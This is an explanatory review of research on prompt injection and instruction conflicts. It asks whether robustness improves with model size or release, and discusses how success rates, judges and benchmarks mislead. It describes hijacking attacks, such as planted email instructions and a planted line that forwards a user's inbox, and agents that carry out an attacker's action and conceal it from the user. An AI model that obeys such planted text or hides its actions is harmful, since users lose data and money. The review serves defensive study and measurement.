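# Does instruction-following robustness improve with model scale and generation?

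## Instruction conflicts, goal hijacking, and the two meanings of "newer and bigger"

Instruction-following robustness is how reliably a language model follows the instructions it should follow when others in its input conflict with them. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes standing instructions for it, called the system prompt, which customers often never see. Customers then type their own requests, called user messages. Many products also let the model open documents, fetch web pages, search an inbox or run other software, and the results are added to the model's input. A single answer can therefore depend on text from a company, a customer and a stranger, any of whom can include instructions.

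This matters more now that models act as well as answer. In November 2026 OpenAI added a wallet to ChatGPT that lets the company's personal agent make purchases the user has approved, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). Such an agent routinely reads web pages written by strangers.

### One stream of text

The application joins these pieces into one sequence before the model processes anything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives every message a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Software then converts the messages into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adds markers to show where each message begins and which role it has.

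An ordinary model turns a word into the same list of numbers, its embedding, whether the word comes from the system prompt or a stranger's web page, and then does the same arithmetic on every token. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions, and models with this change scored better at keeping the two apart. Some separation is therefore possible, but it requires a change to the architecture.

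Databases have a similar security problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have nowhere to enforce such a guarantee, because a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token.

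Models rely on training instead, which comes in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning continues this on example requests paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a request when it might otherwise have just continued the text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automated graders score them, and the developer adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because every stage only shifts probabilities, training can make a model very likely to treat a web page as information rather than instructions, but can't guarantee it.

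The role markers do have some effect, then, but they compete with other cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on models' internal activity to detect which role a model was assigning to a passage. Text in the style of a user message still registered mostly as user text when it was labelled as a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, success rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most. This is only a correlation, but in a test of a different attack, rewording the planted text to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument reduced success from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style helps cause these attacks to succeed.

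### An email with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a caterer. The caterer confirms lunch for twelve on Friday and asks for final numbers by Wednesday. Below the signature, as a joke, the caterer has added a line telling AI assistants to write a limerick about soup instead of a summary. The assistant might respond in several ways:

- It reports that lunch for twelve is confirmed for Friday and that the caterer needs final numbers by Wednesday. It might add that the email contains a line addressed to AI assistants. This is the right response.
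- It writes a limerick about soup. The caterer's line has hijacked the task. A summary with a limerick tacked on the end would be a milder version of the same failure.
- It declines to process the email because of the suspicious line. The caterer gets no limerick, but the user gets no summary either.

The OpenAI paper *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) says that a model should ignore the stray instruction where it can, and refuse only where it has no way to proceed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers almost exactly this case. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take their presence into account when deciding what to do for the user.

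The email's request for final numbers is also an instruction. It belongs in the summary, so a filter that deleted every imperative sentence would ruin the product. If the user had asked the assistant to deal with whatever the caterer needs, sending the numbers would become part of the job, but the limerick would still be doubtful. OpenAI allows this kind of delegation. Its coding assistants should normally follow the instructions in a project's README file, even though the file reaches the model as a tool result and has no authority of its own.

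A limerick does no harm, but in Wallace and colleagues' example, a planted line uses the same mechanism to make an email assistant forward the user's entire inbox to a stranger.

### What the terms mean

The caterer's joke creates an instruction conflict, in which the model's input contains two incompatible instructions. Conflicts can also arise without an attacker. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, built 41 of them from ordinary requirements, such as a system prompt that demands a structured data format and a user who wants plain prose.

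The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions to determine which should prevail in a conflict, usually with the system prompt above the user and the user above documents and tool results. Wallace and colleagues first stated it formally. They compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights, so that any third party can do anything. Under their hierarchy, a model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with the higher-ranked ones. A developer's car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a user asks, but it should not follow an instruction that opposes the developer's or has nothing to do with selling cars. They noted that a model that never followed anything in lower-ranked text would resist every planted instruction but be much less useful.

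Developers have since published their own rankings, which differ in the details. OpenAI puts rules that nobody can override in conversation at the top, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then soft defaults. Anthropic ranks itself above the businesses that deploy Claude, and those businesses above users, but says this is not a strict hierarchy because users have some entitlements that no business can remove. If a test uses a strict order, a model could in principle lose points for doing what its developer intended.

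Models that follow one part of the ranking also don't necessarily follow the rest. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. On average, they followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, but the user over a tool result in only 69.6%.

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types it into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in content that the model will read on someone else's behalf, as the caterer did. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind and showed that it is more worrying because the attacker needs no access to the victim's conversation, only a web page or an email that the victim's model is likely to retrieve.

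Goal hijacking occurs when an injected instruction replaces or adds to the task the model was given. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) introduced the term in *Ignore Previous Prompt* to mean getting a model to print a particular string chosen by the attacker. Later researchers widened it to cover any new task.

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained in a blog post, *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it, for instance by persuading it to help with a scam. Wallace and colleagues observe that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction in the conversation. The two categories overlap somewhat, since Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text impersonates a higher-ranked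 source. Evidence about jailbreaks therefore applies only partly to injection.

Failing to follow a lone instruction is also a separate problem. Balp-Straffon and colleagues first gave eight models each requirement with nothing opposing it, and every model complied at a rate of at least 0.94. When the user's message contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt at rates from 0.10 to 0.96. Some mostly did what the user asked, even though all eight could do what the system prompt asked.

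### Bigger is not the same as newer

Scale means model size or training compute, compared across models that are otherwise built alike. Generation means a developer's successive releases, which differ in size, data and safety training all at once.

Google's open Gemma models allow one comparison across sizes and one across generations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how much more often a model follows an instruction when it is in the system prompt than when both conflicting instructions are in the user's message. A score of zero means the system prompt carries no extra weight. Within the Gemma 4 family, the score rose with size, from −0.03 for the smallest model tested to +0.19 for the next and +0.45 for the largest, which has 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Gemma 3 27B, a model of similar size from the previous generation, scored +0.02. But Gemma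 3's input format has no separate place for a system prompt and puts it in the user's turn. That could plausibly explain the missing effect, and adding parameters would not change the format.

In older tests, by contrast, larger and newer models were generally hijacked more often. Perez and Ribeiro attacked OpenAI's GPT-3 models across 35 application prompts. From the smallest model to the largest, hijacking succeeded 13.8%, 29.5%, 23.8% and 30.5% of the time. Against a newer version of the largest model, it succeeded 58.6% of the time. These were attacks, whereas the Gemma tests used harmless formatting conflicts, so the two sets of results don't form a trend.

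Evidence that newer models are more robust may not show that larger ones are, because a developer may have trained the new release on the same attacks that testers use. Robustness could then improve with every release even if size had no effect or reduced it. The distinction matters a lot for forecasts, because developers will probably keep making models larger for other reasons, whereas gains from safety training last only as long as someone keeps doing the training and it keeps up with the attackers.

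### Shrinks, persists or grows

The weakness may shrink as models improve, because working out who is speaking and what the user wants depends partly on comprehension, and better models comprehend more. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports rising compliance with the company's rules across successive models. OpenAI considers the improvement real but acknowledges that a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. However, the result covers all of OpenAI's rules, not just those on instruction conflicts, and it compares generations, so it can't show the effect of scale.

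David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because every defence tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. This could be true even if the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their aim, is falling. An attacker who can try thousands of times may not mind that most attempts fail.

The weakness may instead grow, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following planted ones. Perez and Ribeiro took their GPT-3 results as a sign that alignment problems might worsen as models improve. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, addressed the same concern.

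Forecasters care about the answer partly because the caterer's email is a fairly clean test of a broader hope that AI systems will come to do what people intend simply by becoming more capable. OpenAI objects that intelligence alone can't settle trade-offs between values, but values are hardly in dispute here, since the user wanted a summary. If capability alone fixes any alignment problem, this looks like a reasonable candidate, although having an attacker makes it harder than some others.

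The answer also affects what people should build. If the weakness persists, David C's advice to limit what the system can do with safeguards that don't depend on the model, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is intolerable, holds indefinitely. If the weakness shrinks far enough, those limits are needed only temporarily. If it grows, each upgrade will require tighter permissions, even as users want to give the more capable agent broader ones.

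## Choosing a measure that tells robustness from inability

Whether this weakness is shrinking depends partly on what one counts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models while hiding the hijack from the user. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attack worked in every scenario. Opus 4.5 looks 17 times as robust when measured by attempts, but not quite three times as robust when measured by scenarios.

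### Attempts, scenarios and tries

The first count is the per-attempt attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The second is the per-scenario rate, which is the share of scenarios that are broken. A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and it counts as broken if any attempt works. For example, the user wants a bill paid, and an attacker plants an instruction to send the money elsewhere. A rate after k tries is a per-scenario rate that allows only k attempts at each scenario. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test with 629 scenarios. It normally gives the attacker one try at each, which makes all three rates the same.

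The right unit depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Someone who emails one assistant once gets one try, while someone who posts a comment on a page that thousands of agents read gets thousands and may need only one to work.

Researchers sometimes compare success rates that allow different numbers of tries per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe a study in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. If a single try works 1% of the time, 392 independent tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the gap may be weak evidence of which method is better.

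Results also depend on the mix of tasks and the format of the input. In *AutoDojo* (2026), automatically generated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases where the user left the agent to work out what to do, but in only 13.9% of those where the user specified everything. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) tested 13 models on injections collected from real web pages. Compliance reached 8% when the pages arrived as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page structure was preserved. A new release can therefore look more robust because testers gave it different tasks or a web reader that preserves page structure.

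### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k.

When the per-attempt success rate p is 0.5%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If the next release cuts p to 0.05%, that chance falls to 39.4%, which is an improvement but much smaller than the tenfold drop in p. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts against the new release still has a 99.3% chance.

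In practice, attempts usually aren't independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten tries, which is close, but 99% for a hundred. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports a similar shortfall. Repeating five attacks 25 times each raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, but independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%.

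The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If an attack works 5% of the time in one scenario and never in nine others, the average is still 0.5%, the same as before. But after 1,000 tries at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken the first and none of the others, so the success rate is 10%, not 99.3%. The spread in difficulty also mattered in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments on an older Llama model. Making the model's output more random left the one-try success rate at around 20% over most settings but raised the rate after 49 tries, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

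Putting an average rate into the formula therefore tends to overstate the danger. It can also understate it, because an attacker who learns from each failure will do better on the fiftieth try than on the first. Measuring the rate after k tries directly, for each kind of product, is safer. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, as VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's own figures, but when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on one try to 78.6% by the 200th.

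### When a weak model looks safe

An attack on an agent succeeds only if the model starts following the planted instruction and then manages to carry it out. A weak model may look robust because it fails at the second step.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They didn't find this very surprising, since weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the injection has worked. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured separately how often web-browsing agents began following the attacker and how often they finished the attacker's task. Depending on the model and setup, the agents began 16% to 86% of the time but finished only 0% to 17% of the time. A later version of *WASP* calls this gap "security by incompetence".

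Newer models don't seem to owe their low scores to this. In *ANGLER* (2026), the older GPT-4o engaged with malicious pop-ups 83.3% of the time, and the attacker got what they wanted 42.3% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol never engaged with more than 5.4% of any of the four kinds of attack planted in the web environment, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never with more than 2.3%. A model that rarely starts isn't failing for lack of skill. (Direct prompt injection still succeeded about a third of the time against both, so these models are hardly immune.)

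An agent may fail to act for reasons other than inability. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a perfect 0% under its default prompt, but the transcripts showed that it often put off financial requests that lacked some detail. The researchers had to tell the agent that it had enough information to act before they could learn much about its resistance. An agent may also run out of time or money. In *INFUSE* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against treating Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% as robustness, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

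The remedy is to run some extra tests. First, see how often each model completes the user's task with no attack present. Then give it the attacker's instruction as an ordinary request from the user, to find out whether it can do it at all. Under attack, record refusals and plain failures separately from cases where the model ignored the injection and did its job. Here are invented results for two models on the same 100 scenarios, with one attempt at each:

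| | Model A (small) | Model B (large) |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, no attack | 40 | 95 |
| Injected task completed when the user asks for it | 20 | 90 |
| Under attack: attacker's goal achieved | 8 | 18 |
| Under attack: model refused | 5 | 7 |
| Under attack: user's task completed, injection ignored | 25 | 70 |
| Under attack: neither task completed | 62 | 5 |
| Attack success rate, all scenarios | 8% | 18% |
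| Attack success rate where the model can do the injected task | 40% | 20% |

B is more robust than A if we count only the injected tasks that each model can do. A could do 20 of the tasks when the user asked for them directly, and it followed 8 of those (40%) when they were injected. B could do 90 and followed 18 (20%). The usual measure makes A look more than twice as robust because it also counts tasks that A couldn't do as attacks it resisted.

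This correction is imperfect because A's 20 tasks are probably the easy ones, and models may be more likely to accept easy tasks. The fairest comparison would use only tasks that both models can do. The uncorrected 8% still matters to someone choosing a model to deploy now, since a failed theft loses no data. But the corrected rate is a better measure of whether robustness improves with scale, because protection that comes from inability disappears as models become more capable.

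Real results sometimes look like column A. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), attacks on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but the model also failed at three quarters of the users' tasks, so the low rate is weak evidence of robustness. Defences can have the same effect on a strong model. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of a standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but with no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

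Testers can also avoid the problem by choosing an injected task that any model can do. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), some injections come with a "witness word" that will almost certainly appear in the answer if the model obeys, and almost never otherwise. This separates obedience from ability. Evtimov and colleagues object that getting a model to print a harmless phrase doesn't show that an attacker could do real damage. Both points seem right to me, because trivial tasks are better for comparing how readily models obey injections and realistic ones are better for estimating harm.

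### Fixed attacks wear out

A fixed attack is a text written in advance and used unchanged against every model. An adaptive attack changes in response to the model's behaviour. Fixed attacks take little effort to run and test every model on the same text, but unlike a real attacker, they don't try something else after failing.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on which attacks are used. CAISI staff, working with the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. AI4I (2026), a research institute, found a similar pattern with jailbreaks. It made roughly 50,000 attempts on each of two leading models with fixed templates, and at most 0.2% worked. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks in the study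 came from attacks that an attacker model rewrote after each refusal.

The source of the fixed attacks also matters, because a test built from attacks on weak models will overstate the robustness of strong ones. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked when replayed against Opus 4.5, while those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

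Adaptive tests also have a drawback because their results depend on the attacker's skill and patience. If experts attack one model for a week and a script attacks another for an hour, comparing the results doesn't show which model is more robust.

Fixed tests also saturate, which means that new models all score near perfect and the test can no longer rank them. *WASP* appeared in spring 2025, and by December its attacks were too weak to seriously test defences, according to *ceLLMate* (2025). The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Anthropic dropped an older injection benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for browser agents across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, that result is still statistically compatible with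 attacks being able to succeed in up to about 2.3% of such situations. Two models that both score zero could differ a lot within that range.

Low attack success rates on an old test may also come from leakage, in which the test's attacks, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. AgentDojo has been public since 2024. Dziemian and colleagues withheld most of their attack texts from the public but gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models so that it could improve them. A later model's resistance to those attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would resist new ones. Dziemian and colleagues also suspect that attacks succeeded less often in coding scenarios than in other tool use (2.5% against 4.8%) partly because the coding transcripts resembled the models' safety training.

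### Deciding whether an attack worked

A programmatic check can mark each run by its outcome, such as whether money moved and to which account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this method partly because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge. But a strict check can miss partial compliance. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports a case where the agent sent money to the attacker but still passed the official AgentDojo check because the transfer had the wrong subject line.

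A model judge can recognise such cases, but it makes mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how these can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Suppose the true success rate is α. The judge correctly flags a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). On average it will report

TPR × α + FPR × (1−α).

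In their example, half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if, for instance, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks and mislabels 16% of failed attacks as successful on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

False positives matter more as models improve. If a judge catches every successful attack but wrongly flags 1% of failed ones, a drop in the true success rate from 0.5% to 0.05% lowers the reported rate only from about 1.5% to 1.05%. The judge's errors hide most of the tenfold improvement. Judges also miss successful attacks. Nguyen and colleagues' single-model judge missed 40% of the hijacks that human annotators identified in a sample, though a panel of three models missed only about 5%.

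Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate depends on how success is defined. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply concealed it. They mostly used a program to check for the action and a model to check for concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only around half of those, so its attack success rate was 8.5%. That rate excludes cases where an agent, for example, wires money to a thief and then admits it, which a user might also want to count.

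### A checklist for claims of improvement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Before concluding much from a claim like this, it is worth asking:

- What is the unit, and how many tries did the attacker get? On the same benchmark, TechFeed gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 0.2% for one try and 2.0% for fifteen.
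- Could the attacker adapt? This benchmark uses a set of 1,130 attacks.
- Could the developer have trained on these attacks or similar ones? Anthropic helped to develop the benchmark.
- How often does each model finish the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often does it refuse or stall?
- Can each model carry out the injected task when the user asks for it?
- Is the gap between the models larger than the sampling error, or are both already near zero?
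- Who or what judged success, and did anyone check its errors on each model separately?
- Did the models have the same tools, safeguards and spending limits?
- Does the ranking hold on other tests? When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

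## Comparing sizes of models that were not trained to resist injection

The effect of size alone is easiest to see in early language models. In 2022, developers trained models to predict text, and sometimes to follow instructions, but did not yet train them to rank one source of instructions above another. Training against injection therefore can't explain any difference in how well large and small models of the same family from that period resisted planted instructions. But most experiments comparing these models date from 2022 to 2024, and the models are long obsolete.

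### Goal hijacking in GPT-3

Perez and Ribeiro published their results in November 2022, when GPT-3 was the most widely deployed language model. They took the 35 application prompts, such as one for correcting grammar, from OpenAI's page of examples and put the attack where the customer's text would normally go. Their software, PromptInject, built the attacks from interchangeable parts, so they could separately vary the wording, the string the model had to print, or the model itself.

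Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025), in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, describe a replication that they carried out in 2022 with the same software. These are the goal-hijacking rates from both:

| Model | Parameters | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 13.8% | 26% |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 29.5% | 31% |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 23.8% | 18% |
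| Davinci, first version | 175 billion | 30.5% | not tested |
| Davinci, second version | 175 billion | 58.6% | not tested |
| Davinci, third version | 175 billion | not tested | 24.3% |

In the original results, the second Davinci was by far the most susceptible model, and only Ada was clearly less susceptible than the rest. Babbage, Curie and the first Davinci were within seven points of one another, with standard deviations of four to six points. The attack success rate rose 17 points from Ada to the first Davinci, which is 500 times larger, and another 28 points from the first Davinci to the second, which is the same size. The replication showed no upward trend.

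Sandoval and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. They write that Davinci appears four times as vulnerable as Ada, but their own tables contradict this. Their better evidence comes from GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, where only 7.9% of attacks succeeded. GPT-2 wrote text related to the planted instruction but didn't carry it out. As described earlier, a model can be protected by its inability to follow instructions, and this protection seems to disappear around the small end of the GPT-3 range.

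The attacker's choices mattered about as much as the model's size. In Perez and Ribeiro's tests, the attack success rate ranged from 49.3% to 70.0% depending on which string the model had to print, and a harmless string worked best. When they tried to make the models reveal the application's prompt, changing the attack's wording raised the success rate from 2.9% to 23.6%. A difference of a few percentage points between two model sizes could therefore easily come from the tester's choice of attack.

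### A contest for tasks that get worse with size

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked the public for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it drew 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. They did not award the $100,000 grand prize or any second prizes, mainly because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then tested them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to exclude tasks that only exploited the quirks of one model family.

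The models ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 training FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a common estimate of the total is

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For the largest GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23. A model can therefore count as larger because it has more parameters or because it saw more text.

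One of the winning tasks was called Prompt Injection. It has 1,000 examples, which work as follows:

1. An instruction tells the model to repeat, or to capitalise, each sentence it receives.
2. A warning tells it not to follow any instructions in those sentences.
3. Several ordinary sentences follow, each with the correct output.
4. The last sentence is a command to do something else, such as translating a word into Spanish.
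5. The tester reads off the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation, which is a copy of the command. In the published example only the first word counts.

If the model gives the correct continuation a probability of p, its loss on that example is −ln p. The loss is 0 at a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.30 at 10%. The task isn't confusing to people, since human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every example they saw.

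The smallest models had a high loss, apparently because they couldn't copy sentences reliably. Loss fell until about 10^21 FLOPs of training compute and then rose in every series of models. Performance therefore followed an inverted U, except that a series whose smallest model was already past the turning point only got worse. The turning point came early, since by the formula above 10^21 FLOPs is enough to train a model of about 560 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, and the largest models in the contest had used several hundred times as much.

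More training had a similar effect to more parameters. Anthropic provided copies of its models saved at 15 points during training. The large models first got better at Prompt Injection and then worse. The small models kept improving, possibly because their training ended before they would have started to get worse.

At large scale, the highest losses came from two series that had been trained further after pretraining. OpenAI had tuned one on outputs that human evaluators rated highly, and Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to tune the other towards responses that people preferred. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models first learn to continue the pattern in the examples, and then become good enough at following instructions to follow the injected one. That would explain why instruction tuning increased the losses, since it trained the models to follow instructions but not to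 distinguish whose instructions to follow. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Anthropic series, because its models were meant to receive input as a dialogue, which the contest didn't provide.

### What the loss can hide

Ten of the 11 winning tasks are multiple choice, so their results include accuracy. The Prompt Injection results include only the loss, which doesn't measure how often a model obeyed the planted command.

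Suppose two models each give the correct continuation a probability of 40%, for a loss of 0.92. The first spreads the remaining 60% thinly over hundreds of words, while the second puts it all on one word that begins to carry out the command. If both always output their most probable word, the first will always copy the sentence and the second will always obey it.

The loss can also rise while behaviour stays the same. If a small model and a larger one both obey the injected instruction every time, but the small model gives the correct continuation a 10% chance and the larger one gives it 1%, their losses are 2.30 and 4.61. An attacker would notice no difference. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that growing confidence in wrong answers could produce inverse scaling on this task.

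Averaging the loss adds another distortion, because a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. A model might give the correct continuation a 90% chance in nine cases and a 0.01% chance in the tenth. It would copy the sentence nine times out of ten, but its average loss would be 1.02, which is worse than the 0.92 of the model that always obeys.

In a study of forecasting by language models, the choice of metric changed the direction of the scaling trend. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) scored the same outputs with two standard rules for grading probabilities and found that more capable models did better under one rule and worse under the other.

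In the published example, the demonstration sentences all begin in lower case, but the planted command already begins with a capital letter, so the model has nothing to capitalise. Partly for that reason, a model might treat the command as a different kind of input. This shouldn't affect the examples that ask only for repetition.

The direction of the result is still fairly credible because it held in every series. But the contest results only support a claim about probabilities, and the number of successful attacks could change much more or much less than the curves suggest.

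### Instructions against memorised text

Three other winning tasks set an instruction against something the model had learned in pretraining:

- *Resisting Correction* asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as a misspelt word. Larger models corrected the mistake more often, and the problem was worse in the series tuned on human feedback.
- *Memo Trap* asks for a well-known saying with a different ending. Most series got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.
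- *Redefine* gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, for instance by setting π to 462, and then asks for its first digit. In every series, the largest model did worse than the smallest.

McKenzie and colleagues put these tasks in the same "strong prior" category as Prompt Injection. They think larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. Models could also learn to obey commands in pretraining, since a command in ordinary text is often followed by someone carrying it out.

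But none of these three tasks includes a second instruction, let alone an attacker. A model could learn to leave spelling mistakes alone and still follow any instruction it found on a web page. The tasks are useful mainly as evidence that, in these models, more capacity didn't automatically make them follow their instructions more closely.

### PaLM and the U-shaped curves

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved steadily on one, and still got worse on four.

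The paper's headline chart shows a U-shaped average, but it covers only ten tasks. Wei and colleagues left out Prompt Injection because a loss can't be averaged with accuracies. Prompt Injection was also one of the four tasks that they still classed as inverse scaling. Here are the results for the four "strong prior" tasks:

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Wei and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
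| Resisting Correction (accuracy) | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap (accuracy) | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| Redefine (accuracy) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss, lower is better) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection with one solved case (loss) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | U-shaped |

These labels involve some judgement, because the difference between the two categories is small: the largest model recovered 39% of the lost performance on Memo Trap and 26% on Prompt Injection. Whichever label is used, a recovery seen only in the largest model of one family is weak evidence about still larger models.

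On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the 540-billion-parameter model still did worse than the 1-billion-parameter model, so "U-shaped" can also sound more reassuring than it should. On Prompt Injection, the largest model's loss of 1.7 means that it typically gave the correct continuation a probability of about 18%, compared with 74% for the smallest model.

The standard prompt already contained ordinary sentences with correct outputs. Adding one complete example in which the right response was to copy a planted command cut the largest model's loss from 1.7 to 0.4. McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding solved examples improved the trend on this task in other model families. A developer could put such an example in the system prompt, but a real attacker could plant a command that doesn't resemble the example.

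Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task", which in Prompt Injection is the planted command. In their account, small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they give confident wrong answers, and large models learn to ignore it. If this is right, large enough models should eventually recover fully, but Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and didn't test it.

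McKenzie and colleagues were more pessimistic about injection than about most of the other tasks. They thought susceptibility was likely to keep growing with model size, because training didn't distinguish instructions from user input or from the model's own output. They thought developers could reduce the problem by training models with special markers for the different parts of the input. The disagreement is mainly about whether comprehension alone can make up for the missing distinction, and PaLM's small recovery is consistent with either view.

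### Translate the question or answer it

In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested models on translation, a more realistic task than repeating sentences. They collected 817 English questions, made German, French, Romanian and Russian versions, and asked models to translate them into or out of English. In the attacked version, they added a prefix to each question that instructed the model to answer it instead of translating it.

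They counted a response as a translation if it ended with a question mark. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores how closely the wording matches a reference translation, and it can fail badly here. In one of their examples, a good translation of a question scored 23 and an answer to the question scored 39. The question-mark test is cruder but catches most such cases. However, a model that merely repeats the question in the original language also passes.

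With no attack, most families improved as they grew. With the attack, the results depended on the family and the prompt:

| Models | Conditions | Resistance as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT, up to 175B | One example translation; English to German or French | Rose, then fell sharply |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | No example; into English | Fell |
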